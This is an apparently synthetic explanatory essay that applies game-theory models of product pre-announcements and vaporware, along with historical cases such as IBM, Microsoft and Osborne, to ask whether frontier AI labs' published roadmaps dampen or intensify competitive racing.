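# Does publishing frontier model roadmaps dampen or intensify competitive racing?

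## What a model roadmap is and what racing means

In the AI industry, a roadmap is a public statement of what a company intends to build or release, with dates or at least an order of steps. The roadmaps that attract the most attention come from frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the best available capability. Customers use them to plan purchases, investors use them to judge prospects, and rivals read them too. A lab that learns of a competitor's plans for the autumn may relax, give up or hurry. Hurrying can leave less time for safety tests, so the lab's response also matters to people outside the industry.

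Lawmakers define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53, according to the Center for Data Innovation, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. In looser, ordinary usage, a frontier lab is one whose best model is close to the best anyone has. A frontier lab's main input is compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so more compute for one leaves less for the others.

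### Why being first may pay

The best sales evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many labs and can switch between them by changing one line of text. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales there and found that the typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rival labs took about four fifths of what it lost. From the same data, they estimated that if one of three leading labs, each with 27 percent of the market, moves ahead by 0.3 standard deviations of capability, its share rises to 46 percent, and if it falls behind by the same amount, its share drops to 14 percent. The frontier advances by roughly one standard deviation a year, so 0.3 is less than four months of progress.

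However, OpenRouter's customers are the ones who can leave most easily, and the data do not include large companies with negotiated contracts. Being early might bring a more lasting advantage with other customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat histories, technical set-up and links to other software as ties between users and the American labs that came first. Those ties can break when the price gap is wide enough, and they look weak among consumers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which the average active user had 2.83 chatbots and only 17.6 percent kept to one, though the respondents were probably more technical than the public.

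Leads are also short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the capability index of the research group Epoch AI for about a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that the industry favourite changed from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic between one autumn and the following spring. This evidence suggests that coming first mostly gives a lab a few very good months. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead treats the race to artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, as nearly winner-takes-all, so that one future lead would be decisive. Sales data cannot settle whether that is true, but labs that hold this view will act as if every month counts.

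### Five kinds of announcement

Labs announce at least five different things, and a rival has reason to treat them differently.

- A release date tells when a product will reach customers.
- A capability target names something a future system should be able to do by some date, with no promise to sell it. In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* recorded.
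- An investment announcement concerns computing power; the $1.4 trillion in that headline is one.
- A progress disclosure reveals what the lab has already achieved internally. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.
- A waiting condition states what would make the lab slow down, or hold a model back.

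A lab can sometimes prove a claim about its progress as soon as it makes it, for example by publishing the evidence, but nobody can check a date or a target until it falls due.

Real statements can be harder to classify than the list suggests. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a short plan for two models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When asked when they would arrive, he answered "weeks / months", according to the text preserved by Willison (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5 in a matter of months* (2025) interpreted this as weeks for GPT-4.5 and months for GPT-5. The answer counts as a release date, although it is vague.

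The other three samples come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how much of the company's research AI already does. One is progress disclosure, reporting that in mid-August, AI agents in the research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Another is a waiting condition. It commits the company to respond to unacceptable safety risks, including by slowing or stopping work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it gives no threshold and leaves the judgement to OpenAI.

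One OpenAI statement is hard to classify as either a capability target or a progress disclosure. It reports "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". The date was already public, so rivals learn something new only if they read the statement as a disclosure that OpenAI thinks it is on schedule, which could be important news. The statement probably belongs with the targets, because "strong" is too vague to check, but a competitor with other reasons to worry could reasonably read it as a disclosure.

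Warnings cause the same problem. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model while defenders patched the flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) points out that such a warning can advertise a technical advance. By explaining why it was restricting access, Anthropic also told competitors how far it had got.

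### Three things "racing" can mean

The kind of racing that matters for roadmaps is a developer moving faster than it would choose to if no rival could get ahead. A developer that hurries to meet customer demand is not racing by this definition, because it would hurry even without rivals.

Racing can mean releasing models earlier, putting more money, staff or compute into research, or doing less safety testing. Writers on the subject often pick one meaning and build a model around it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) treats racing as the neglect of safety. It uses a game in which two companies choose each round between safe development, worth 1.0 units of progress, and unsafe development, worth 1.5. Whoever is ahead at the end takes a prize of 100, and every unsafe round adds to a company's own risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give each firm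 a single speed between zero and one, where zero is pausing and one is racing. Pacing lies between the two, with capability growing no faster than safety work can match.

In Gan's model, a lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, but that share is a poor measure of how fast the lab advances. The period modeled runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the illustrative calibration, this takes 18 months when half the compute goes to capability research. Cutting that share to a quarter lengthens the period only to 22.1 months, because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing.

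A lab can race in one sense of the word without racing in another. Suppose Lab B plans to release a model on 1 October, after eight weeks of safety tests, and devotes half its compute to research. Lab A then announces a stronger model for mid-September. B might rush to release first. It might equally decide that its October model would be outdated by then, drop it, and use the compute it had set aside for serving customers to develop a successor.

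| Lab B | Release | Compute for research | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1 October | 50% | 8 weeks |
| B hurries | 1 September | 50% | 4 weeks |
| B skips a model | 1 February | 65% | 8 weeks |

If B responds to A's announcement by skipping a model and spending more on research, racing has eased as measured by launches but intensified as measured by research spending.

Something similar happened inside OpenAI in August 2026, though the cause was a safety restriction rather than a rival. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined work on Astra to more secure systems. OpenAI reports that in the following week, Astra's computing allocation fell by 59.2 percent in the training work the company analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

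### Four terms from game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Four of its terms come up whenever economists discuss announcements.

Cheap talk is a statement that is free to make, binds no one, and that nobody can check at the time, such as an executive's post that the next model is "a few months away." It can still be true, because two labs that both want to avoid launching in the same week have good reason to tell each other the truth.

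A commitment is a statement that is damaging or impossible to go back on. Suppose the lab signs a contract to deliver the model to a large customer by 1 June and owes a penalty for every week of delay. The date may be the same one the executive posted, but the lab now loses money if it is late.

Signalling means revealing private information through an action that not everyone would benefit from taking. For example, a lab might invite outside testers to examine an unfinished model and publish whatever they find. This is good publicity if the model is strong but would be a damaging embarrassment if it were weak, so rivals can infer something about the model's strength from the invitation, before any results appear.

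Preemption is acting earlier than planned in order to act before a rival. Lab B preempts Lab A when it brings its launch forward from October to the start of September.

A plan can move from one category to another. A trillion-dollar data-centre programme is close to cheap talk while it exists only in a speech, and becomes a commitment as the lab signs contracts it cannot cancel. The contracts are also a signal if only a lab confident of its future revenue would sign them.

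### What rivals learn without a roadmap

Frontier labs are not very good at secrecy, so comparing a lab that publishes its plans with one that tries to keep them secret can mislead. In March 2026 Anthropic left a draft blog post in an unsecured, searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the draft described a model called Claude Mythos, said that its training was complete and set out a cautious release that would begin with a small group of early users. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model. The leak in effect gave competitors a roadmap that Anthropic had not decided to publish.

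Partners and employees also leak information about unreleased models. On 16 October 2026, Microsoft updated some public code to include a reference to GPT-6.1 Terra, an unannounced OpenAI model, as 梦瑶 (2026) reported in *Anthropic和OpenAI新模型，被曝即将上线* for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI released Terra ten days later. In *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*, Morales (2026) relayed staff accounts of models that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released.

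Competitors can also infer a lab's plans from public evidence. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements, where a competitor would easily notice a sudden run of openings for chip designers. Data centres are even harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates each site's power from cooling equipment measured on satellite images, and forecasts completion dates from construction progress and permit filings. The sites it tracks need between one and 3.6 years from the start of building to reach a gigawatt, which gives rivals long notice. Competitors can forecast release dates too. OpenAI lists five launches of GPT models between 9 July and 26 October 2026, so a competitor could expect another within weeks without any announcement.

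A roadmap's effect depends on how much its contents differ from what a rival would have guessed. Some announcements add little. For example, a competitor who has seen Terra's name in Microsoft's code gains little from an official date published a few days later. A waiting condition adds more, because rivals cannot learn from satellite images what would make a lab stop. Leaks also tend to leave out the caveats, and a rival who sees only part of a plan may imagine that the rest is worse than it is.

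### Reassures, deters or provokes

There are three main answers to the question of what a published roadmap does to a competitor.

One effect of publishing a roadmap is to reassure rivals. A lab may be hurrying mostly because it fears that another lab is secretly about to pull ahead, and a rival's published plan can reduce that fear. Gan models an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, each bears all the danger that its own research adds, and in the model they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a while.

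Others expect a roadmap to deter competitors. If the announced model looks good enough and close enough to release, a competitor may decide that competing is not worth the money and cut its effort or stay out of the market. Economists call keeping a competitor out of the market entry deterrence. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a firm 0.3 standard deviations behind its rivals invests almost nothing.

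The last answer is that publishing a roadmap provokes competitors. A competitor that learns the release date knows what it has to beat and moves sooner. Zhang and colleagues describe the market for frontier models as a preemption game, because a small lead shifts so much revenue. A lab that expects this reaction has a reason to keep its roadmap private. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* implies that this reason is strongest for the labs whose leads are most valuable and still open to challenge, since they lose the most when a competitor speeds up.

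## When an announced date is believed

A roadmap can reassure, deter or provoke only if someone at least partly believes it. That is usually the rival, but it can also be the rival's customers. A lab that is sure a competitor's September date is false may still have to respond if large buyers delay signing contracts until September.

### Why a free statement can be empty

Suppose a company can call its next product excellent or mediocre and faces no penalty if the description is wrong. It wants customers to wait for the product whatever its quality, so it always says "excellent." Customers who understand this ignore the claim, which leaves the company with no reason to be accurate. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

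A lab that wants its rival to give up has an incentive to announce an early date whether or not it can meet it, so the rival has reason to doubt the announcement. This conflict of interest is absent when two labs are only trying to avoid launching in the same week.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence are nearly empty in this sense. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) collects several from company leaders. In September 2024 Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days would end in 2030 and five thousand in 2038, and people disagree about what would count as superintelligence. According to the paper, such shifting dates often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. Rivals can't tell whether the forecasts are sincere.

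### A company that has to sell again

Vaporware is the computer industry's word for products that arrive very late or never. In *Vaporware*, Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) asked whether customers can learn anything from a company's announcements if the company will have another product to sell later.

The model has one company, its customers and two product cycles. In each cycle, the company develops a product that is either good or poor. The company knows its own capability, which is how likely any one of its products is to be good, while customers know only how capability varies among companies. The company learns the quality of its current product early and announces it, truthfully or not. Customers then either buy an existing product from someone else or wait, and those who buy cannot switch later. When the new product arrives, everyone sees whether the announcement was true.

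The second cycle is the last, so the company has no future reputation to protect and would call any product good. Customers therefore ignore the announcement and rely on the company's reputation, meaning their estimate of its capability. If the company has a poor product in the first cycle, lying persuades more customers to wait but hurts its reputation in the second, while admitting the product is poor loses customers now but leaves it with a better reputation.

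Admitting it pays when

δ × (A − B) × [θH + (1 − θ)L] ≥ (C − D) × L

The right-hand side is the extra profit the company makes now by lying about a poor product. C customers wait if it says "good" and D if it says "poor", and each brings in a profit of L. The left-hand side is the extra profit it can expect later from having told the truth. Next time, A customers wait if the company was truthful and B if it lied. Each brings in H if the next product is good, which has probability θ, and L if it is poor. δ is the weight the company puts on the next cycle.

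A more capable company (one with a higher θ) expects to earn more from each customer its reputation brings in. Companies above some level of capability therefore tell the truth about a poor product, and companies below it lie. All companies with good products say so.

To illustrate how much information gets through, suppose capability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, H is twice L, δ is six sevenths, and the number of customers who wait rises in proportion to their confidence in the product. The dividing line is then 0.5. In the table, one unit of profit is what a poor product would earn from the extra customers who would wait if they were certain it was good.

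| Company's chance of a good product | Gain now from lying | Loss next cycle from having lied | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.46 | Lies |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.57 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.69 | Tells the truth |

In this example, half of all products are good, but companies call them good 87.5 percent of the time. A customer who hears "good" should therefore raise the estimated chance that the product is good from 50 percent to only 57 percent, while a customer who hears "poor" can be certain it is poor. In the next cycle, customers see a 22 percent chance of a good product from a company that lied and a 67 percent chance from one that admitted its product was poor. For roadmaps, this suggests that rivals should believe a lab that announces a delay much more readily than one that announces an early date.

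Choi and colleagues prove that customers are better off on average when companies can make announcements, even though some companies lie, because customers discount what they hear. The company's profits can rise or fall. If companies care too little about the next cycle, none of them tells the truth about a poor product and announcements again give customers no information, as in Haan's 2003 model of deterrence, where every company claims to have an innovation.

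Frontier labs release models often, so lying about one could hurt sales of the next within months, which gives labs a reason to be honest. However, the theoretical model takes the speed of technical progress as given, so it does not show whether announcements make anyone do research faster.

### When a good reputation makes lying pay

In *Vaporware* (1996), Levy, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled false release dates rather than false claims about quality, and reached a less comforting conclusion. In his model, two firms sell equivalent products, each of which becomes more useful as more people own it. One firm will release an upgrade in period 3, 4 or 5, and only that firm knows which. Customers flock to it one period before they expect the upgrade, so a firm with a later release date gains by announcing an earlier one.

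Whether a firm lies about its release date depends on how trusting customers are. If customers initially put the chance of a period 3 release above one half and of a period 4 release above one third, the firms that will release in periods 4 and 5 both announce period 3. If both chances are below those thresholds, every firm tells the truth, because a lie would win too few customers. If only one is above its threshold, only the slowest firm lies. Levy describes successful vaporware as a firm cashing in on its reputation.

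Levy's result differs from Choi and colleagues' largely because Levy's firm has just one upgrade to sell, so it has no later product that a good reputation would help. Levy suggested that a firm with several upgrades might keep its dates for years and then exploit the trust it had built by announcing a false one. An AI lab that believes one future lead will be decisive may treat the model that decides it as its last product cycle. The lab would then have the least reason to protect its reputation, and its record of kept dates would make a false date more convincing.

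Both models also assume that the company knows what it will deliver, but AI researchers often don't know this in advance. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) shows that even a firm that keeps its word whenever it can may expect its reputation to deteriorate. A missed date is therefore weaker evidence of lying than either model implies.

### How late software was

Bayus, Jain and Rao studied announcements of new software in *Truth or Consequences* (2001) and found that most products came out late, some of them very late. In January 1988, the magazine editor Stewart Alsop listed the Macintosh version of the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 as three months late, IBM's OS/2 1.1 as nine months late and WordPerfect for Macintosh as twelve. Many delays were innocent. Ashton-Tate, for instance, had its database program dBase IV ready to release but held it back to support a newly adopted standard.

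Bayus, Jain and Rao thought that some lateness was deliberate. In their model, a potential competitor uses a dominant firm's announced date to judge the firm's development costs. An early date suggests that the firm can develop cheaply and will be hard to beat, so a firm with higher costs has a reason to announce an early date that it will miss.

The relation between a firm's development costs and the accuracy of its announced dates has been described as curved. This could happen if the penalty for missing a date grows with the length of the delay. A low-cost firm can announce an early date honestly because it can meet it. A firm with somewhat higher costs might announce the same date and arrive three months late, if the benefit of announcing early outweighs the penalty. A firm that would arrive two years late might find the penalty too high and announce its true date. Accuracy would then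 be lowest among firms with mid-range costs.

Choi and colleagues object that Bayus, Jain and Rao assume false announcements harm the firm that makes them, without explaining how. The objection is fair, but false announcements could harm the firm in several ways.

### What makes a date costly to miss

Investors seem to punish delay. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), Hendricks and Singhal examined 101 firms that publicly admitted they would miss a promised launch date. Around the time of the admission, the firms' market value fell by an average of 5.25 percent, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance* (2008) followed 450 firms and found that sales relative to assets fell by a median of between 6 and 11 percent over three years. Singhal, quoted by Georgia Tech, says delays are especially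 harmful to software and hardware firms because their product life cycles are short and competition is intense.

These figures probably overstate the penalty for lying. A late product loses sales even if the original date was honest, and a firm that had announced the later date from the start might have lost much of the same value then. Some firms also accept the loss knowingly. *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays* (Mitchell, 2023) notes that companies sometimes hold back a product on purpose to protect sales of an existing one.

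AI customers notice delays too, though this may not hurt the lab much. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) quotes Reddit users who had watched demonstrations of OpenAI's GPT-4o model responding to live video and then could not use the feature. One described the company's habits as "hype first, delivery whenever they feel like it". Another, who was still paying for a plan, complained of having none of the new features.

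Visible spending can make an announcement more believable if a weak company would lose money by copying it. *Reputation, Disclosure, and the Scope of Entry* (2025) models an established firm that can pay for an early response to competition to look capable and discourage entrants. If strong and weak firms always paid, entrants would learn nothing from the response, and the weak firm would not recover its cost. The weak firm therefore cannot always copy the strong one, and entrants learn something from seeing the response. For a lab, the equivalent might be buying chips for a training run. The purchase is evidence that the lab is serious about the model, but much weaker evidence about whether it will arrive in June or December.

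### The cost of being believed

When customers believe a company's announcement of a new product, they may stop buying what it already sells, which can hurt the company. This is called the Osborne effect. In early 1983 the Osborne Computer Corporation showed journalists the successor to its Osborne 1 computer. Dealers heard about it and cancelled their orders for the old machine. The company went bankrupt that September.

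The announcement may not be solely to blame. A competitor, Kaypro, was already taking sales with a cheaper computer that had a bigger screen, and Osborne reportedly spent $2 million turning leftover circuit boards into finished machines. But the mechanism is real enough that companies plan around it.

*Vaporware* (2008) weighs this loss against the sales that a misleading announcement takes from rivals. It concludes that vaporware is profitable only for a firm with a low market share and a new product much better than the existing one. A firm with a large share has more current sales to lose. This conclusion contradicts the usual view that dominant firms use vaporware most, and it gives rivals some reason to believe a market leader that announces early.

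Both effects are probably weaker for AI models than for 1980s computers. A customer who bought an Osborne 1 had spent nearly $2,000 on a machine that would soon be out of date. A developer who pays for an AI model by use can start today and switch when something better arrives, so an announcement from the lab or a rival gives little reason to wait. Companies negotiating contracts for a year or more have more reason to wait. A lab with many such customers has more to lose by announcing early, and more to gain if its rivals' customers hold off.

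### The defence of IBM

The belief that reputation keeps companies honest was tested when the US government accused IBM of announcing computers prematurely to hurt competitors. Defending IBM in 1983, Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood argued that broken promises "lead quickly to a loss of credibility and sales" (quoted in Choi and colleagues). They therefore considered deliberate falsehood "highly improbable".

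In 1964 Control Data, a much smaller company than IBM, had the fastest computer in the world, the 6600. IBM announced faster models of its own. According to Time's *Computers*, many potential buyers held off, and Control Data lost as many as 50 sales, though it was also having trouble debugging the 6600. Time reported that IBM was slow to produce its rival machine, the 360/91, and discontinued it after making only a few. The Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600's Five Year Reign* states that IBM never shipped its "6600 killer".

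None of this proves that IBM lied, but a broken promise did not quickly destroy its credibility. In 1985 the New York Times reported that an announcement, or even a rumour, of a future IBM product was still enough to slow competitors' sales. Customers may have been rational to believe IBM, since it delivered most of what it announced. But as Levy's model predicts, a company with a good record can occasionally announce a false date and still be believed.

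Microsoft's experience suggests that reputation can also work too slowly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Caldera, Inc. v Microsoft Corp* (1999) describes how Microsoft responded when a small competitor, Digital Research, announced in April 1990 that its DR DOS 5.0 operating system would be available in eight weeks. Microsoft immediately told the trade press about its own MS-DOS 5.0. A product manager then flew to several countries and told dozens of computer makers to expect it by September. It came out about nine months after that. Journalists had become suspicious by mid-October, but Caldera, which brought the suit, alleged that computer makers had already put off switching to DR DOS. The manager's year-end evaluation credited the campaign with weakening Digital Research's "window of opportunity".

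Caldera's expert called the September date unattainable, partly because it left only three months for outside users to test the product. The court refused to dismiss the claim before trial, but it did not find that Microsoft had lied. The timing is still a problem for the reputation argument, because doubts took about six months to surface, roughly twice as long as a typical frontier AI model on OpenRouter takes to lose half its revenue share.

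Legal penalties are slower still. Levy explains that an early announcement breaks US antitrust law only if it is knowingly false and helps the company gain, keep or use market power, and that intent is hard to prove. The Utah court's ruling came nine years after Microsoft's announcement. *Control Data Corporation* recounts that Control Data also sued IBM, and that a partial settlement in 1973 let it buy an IBM subsidiary on favourable terms. But the threat of liability seems to have influenced IBM's behaviour more than concern for its reputation did. IBM avoided announcing products early while the government's case was running, and started again once it ended.

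## How an announcement can deter a rival

Suppose Lab B is developing an AI model for accountants when Lab A announces a similar one for the autumn. B expects revenue of $100 million if A's model never arrives and $40 million if it does. Finishing its own model will cost B $60 million, so B would make a profit of $40 million if A doesn't deliver and lose $20 million if it does. B's best alternative project would earn a profit of $10 million. B switches to that project once it thinks A is more likely than not to deliver, because its expected profit from finishing is then below $10 million.

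The argument that an announcement deters a rival has four premises:

1. The rival believes the date, at least enough to act on it.
2. The rival expects fewer customers because of the announcement.
3. The rival has not yet sunk its costs, meaning that it has not spent most of the money and cannot get it back.
4. The rival can profitably do something else.

### How much the rival has to believe

An announcement can deter a rival even if the rival doubts it. The obvious objection to the first premise is that B knows why A might exaggerate and, unlike most customers, employs people who can judge what A is able to build.

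*Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) models an established firm that sells a durable product over two periods. Only the firm knows whether it will have a new version ready for the second period. A rival can pay to enter the market in that period, but earns nothing if the new version exists.

The firm wants customers and the entrant to believe opposite things. Customers pay more for the current product if they think nothing will replace it soon, while the entrant stays out if it expects a new version. A firm with a new version therefore has a reason to act like a firm without one, so that customers pay more, and a firm without one has a reason to act as if it had one, to keep the entrant out. Haan proves that the two kinds of firm behave the same way in any equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that nobody would gain by changing alone. Both claim to have a new version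 and sell the same amount of the current product.

The formulas in Haan's *Supplemental Materials* show that an announcement can deter a rival even when the rival thinks it is probably a bluff. If the formulas are scaled so that the entrant would earn $27.8 million against a bluffing firm, and entry costs $20 million, entering pays only if the chance of a bluff is above 72 percent. An entrant that puts the chance at 70 percent therefore stays out.

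However, every firm makes the same claim, so the entrant learns nothing from it. The entrant stays out of the market because it cannot rule out a new version. By the same logic, an AI lab with a strong record of releases might deter a start-up without announcing anything, and the start-up would enter if it had proof that the lab had nothing ready.

Customers lose on average. If a real new version and a bluff are equally likely, their benefit from the current product, minus its price, is about 6 percent lower than if they knew the truth. On Haan's scale they pay 0.625 for it, but would pay 0.50 if they knew a replacement was coming and 0.73 if they knew none was. People who buy from a bluffing firm therefore pay less than they would if they knew the truth, even though no competitor arrives later, and people who buy just before a genuine new version pay more.

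Haan adds that a firm able to bluff when its research fails expects higher profits, so it may pay for research it would otherwise have skipped. Customers could then gain overall. The effect on racing is more complicated, because keeping an entrant out would have made the established firm do more research.

### Customers who wait

An announcement can also take away customers the rival was counting on. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied products with network effects, which become more useful as more people use them. Even assuming that announcements are true and that everyone believes them, they found that an announcement can decide which of two incompatible products wins, and that the wrong one may win.

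In a simple example, Ana needs a product in January, Ben in February and Carla in March. Each buys once and cannot switch. The old product is worth 4 to a customer and the new one is worth 9, plus 3 for every other user of the same product. Each month of waiting reduces that value by 1. The two products have the same price, but the new one goes on sale only in March.

Without an announcement, Ana and Ben buy the old product. In March, Carla can choose the old product, worth 10 to her with two other users, or the new one, worth 9 to her as its only user. She buys the old one, and the new product fails.

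Now suppose the maker of the new product announces it in February, after Ana has bought the old one. If Ben buys the old product, Carla will do the same and he will get 10. If he waits and buys the new one in March, Carla will prefer to join him, because the new product will then be worth 12 to her and the old one only 7. Ben will get 11, which is 12 minus 1 for the wait, so he waits.

| Announcement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total | Winner |
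|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | Old product |
| February | 4 | 11 | 12 | 27 | New product |
| January | 13 | 14 | 15 | 42 | New product |

The February announcement is honest, and Ben and Carla are right to act on it, but the customers as a group are still worse off because Ana has a product that nobody else uses. An announcement in January, before Ana bought, would have made all three better off. The February announcement also gives a rival good reason to stay out of the market. A firm planning to sell a compatible copy of the old product from February would have had Ben and Carla as potential customers, but the announcement leaves it with none.

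賴孚權's *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"* (2009) distinguish two advantages of announcing: the new product has more users when it goes on sale, and fewer users are attached to the old one. The notes also compare an announcement with a price cut. In the example, the new product's maker could win Carla without an announcement by offering a discount of slightly more than 1, whereas the February announcement wins both Carla and Ben at no cost.

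False announcements can work in the same way. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects*, considered two customers and a new product that is only slightly better than the old one. If the first customer buys the old product, the second does too. If the first customer waits, the new product's maker sells to both. Persuading the first customer to wait therefore wins two sales, which tempts the maker to exaggerate. The customer who waits for a mediocre product goes without the old one in the meantime.

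Some evidence suggests that customers do wait. *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War* (Dranove and Gandal, 2000) found that announcing DIVX, an incompatible type of video disc, slowed the adoption of DVDs.

Pay-per-use AI models fit the theory badly, because customers can switch whenever something better arrives. How well a model works for one developer also depends little on which model other developers choose. Network effects are probably stronger for the things around a model, such as a standard for connecting it to other software or a marketplace for add-ons. Add-on developers want to build for the system that most customers will have, so they might well wait for one that has been announced.

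### When an announcement attracts competitors

A stronger objection to the second premise is that the announcement may lead the rival to expect more customers. A firm that announces a product for accountants reveals that it thinks accountants will pay for one.

Ofek and Turut (2013) model this problem in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*. An established firm and a potential rival each have a private estimate of how large a new market will be. The established firm can announce its plans truthfully, announce a product it does not intend to develop, or develop one without announcing it. Silence can deter the rival by making the market look poor.

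Which of these works depends on how good the firm is at judging markets. Suppose a market has an even chance of being large. A large market is worth $100 million to a single seller or $20 million to each of two sellers, and a small one is worth nothing. The established firm researches the market first, then develops a product only if the results are encouraging. It never mistakes a small market for a large one, but it sometimes overlooks a large one. A skilled firm recognises 90 percent of large markets and a weak one half. The table gives the revenue that a rival with no research of its own would expect from entering.

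| What the rival observes | Skilled firm | Weak firm |
|---|---|---|
| An announcement the rival takes as true | $20 million | $20 million |
| Silence the rival takes to mean "no plans" | $9 million | $33 million |
| A firm that always announces, or never does | $14 million | $30 million |

If the skilled firm never announces anything, the rival expects to earn $14 million from entering, before entry costs. If the firm did make an announcement, that figure would rise to $20 million. The rival would learn that it had to share the market, but also that the market was certainly large, and the second fact raises its expected earnings by more than the first lowers them. If entry costs $17 million, the announcement would lead the rival to enter when it would otherwise have stayed out.

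For the weak firm, staying silent is riskier than announcing. Its research misses so many large markets that the rival learns little about demand from its silence, and mainly concludes that it would probably have the market to itself. If the firm always announces, whatever it intends, the rival expects to earn $30 million by entering, compared with $33 million if it hears nothing. Entry costs $32 million, so the announcement keeps the rival out even though it reveals nothing about the firm's plans.

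Ofek and Turut reach the same pattern in their fuller model, which also includes the benefit of making customers wait:

- Announcing falsely pays when the firm is weak at forecasting and gains little from customers who wait.
- Staying silent pays when the firm is good at forecasting and gains little from customers who wait.
- Announcing truthfully pays when the firm is good at forecasting and gains a lot from customers who wait.

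The last result holds even without a penalty for lying. A skilled firm with a product on the way accepts some extra competition because it gains more from the customers who wait for that product than it loses to the competitor. If the firm had no product coming, it would have nothing to sell those customers, and a false announcement would only attract a competitor.

Even then, the rival can also sell to customers who postpone a purchase, and Ofek and Turut's *Technical Appendix* (2012) notes that this larger market encourages the rival to do more research. If the established firm's real plans tend to leak, the rival may also wait for a leak before deciding, at the risk of arriving late. AI labs' plans leak often enough to make waiting a sensible response to a vague roadmap.

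Staying silent can also hurt a company. According to *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* (Mukherjee, 2017), the computer maker HP was working on its own tablet, the Slate 500, when Apple announced the iPad in 2010, but HP said nothing about the Slate's features. Consumers reacted badly and HP's share price suffered.

A leading AI lab can probably forecast demand for applications well, because it sees what customers already use its models for. If it announces a product for accountants, start-ups have good reason to think that accountants are a market worth pursuing. If the model is right, such a lab should keep quiet about its next application unless it needs customers to wait, as it might when a large company is about to sign a three-year contract with a rival.

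### Money already spent

The third premise often fails because announcements come late. Suppose B had already spent $50 million of the $60 million when A made its announcement. B can't recover that money. Even if A is certain to deliver, B can now spend the remaining $10 million to earn $40 million. That $30 million gain is better than the $10 million from the alternative, so B finishes the model.

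Mukherjee recounts that when Apple announced the iPad 2 in 2011, HP responded by announcing its next tablet, the TouchPad, and describing its features in detail. Journalists were impressed, and some HP customers put off switching to Apple. But Apple already had its product, so HP could at most hope to keep customers. HP did not deliver what it had promised, and Apple came to lead the market.

An announcer could avoid the problem by speaking before rivals commit themselves, but release dates announced far in advance are the hardest to believe. A lab that says it will release a model in three weeks may have a finished model to show, though its competitors have probably paid for most of their own by then. If the lab instead describes a model three years away, competitors still have time to change their plans, but it has much less evidence to support the date. Deterrence works best between these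 extremes, and that interval may be short in an industry where rivals replace each other's models within months.

Announcements have more opportunity to deter rivals from long construction projects, because a competitor that has not yet signed for a data centre's land, power and chips can still decide against building it. A data-centre announcement backed by signed contracts might therefore deter rivals more than the announcement of an AI model. It resembles the early announced dates in Bayus, Jain and Rao's model, which make a firm look like a low-cost competitor, but signed contracts are harder to fake.

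### What the rival would do instead

B could abandon its model for accountants because it had a better project to work on. If it had no other project, and dropping this one meant paying $30 million for idle staff and chips, it would finish the model even if it were certain to lose $20 million.

An AI lab that drops one project can usually move to another, because chips that can train a model for accountants can also train one for lawyers, or a stronger general model. It is therefore easy to push a lab out of one project but difficult to make it do less work overall. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra for safety reasons, it moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

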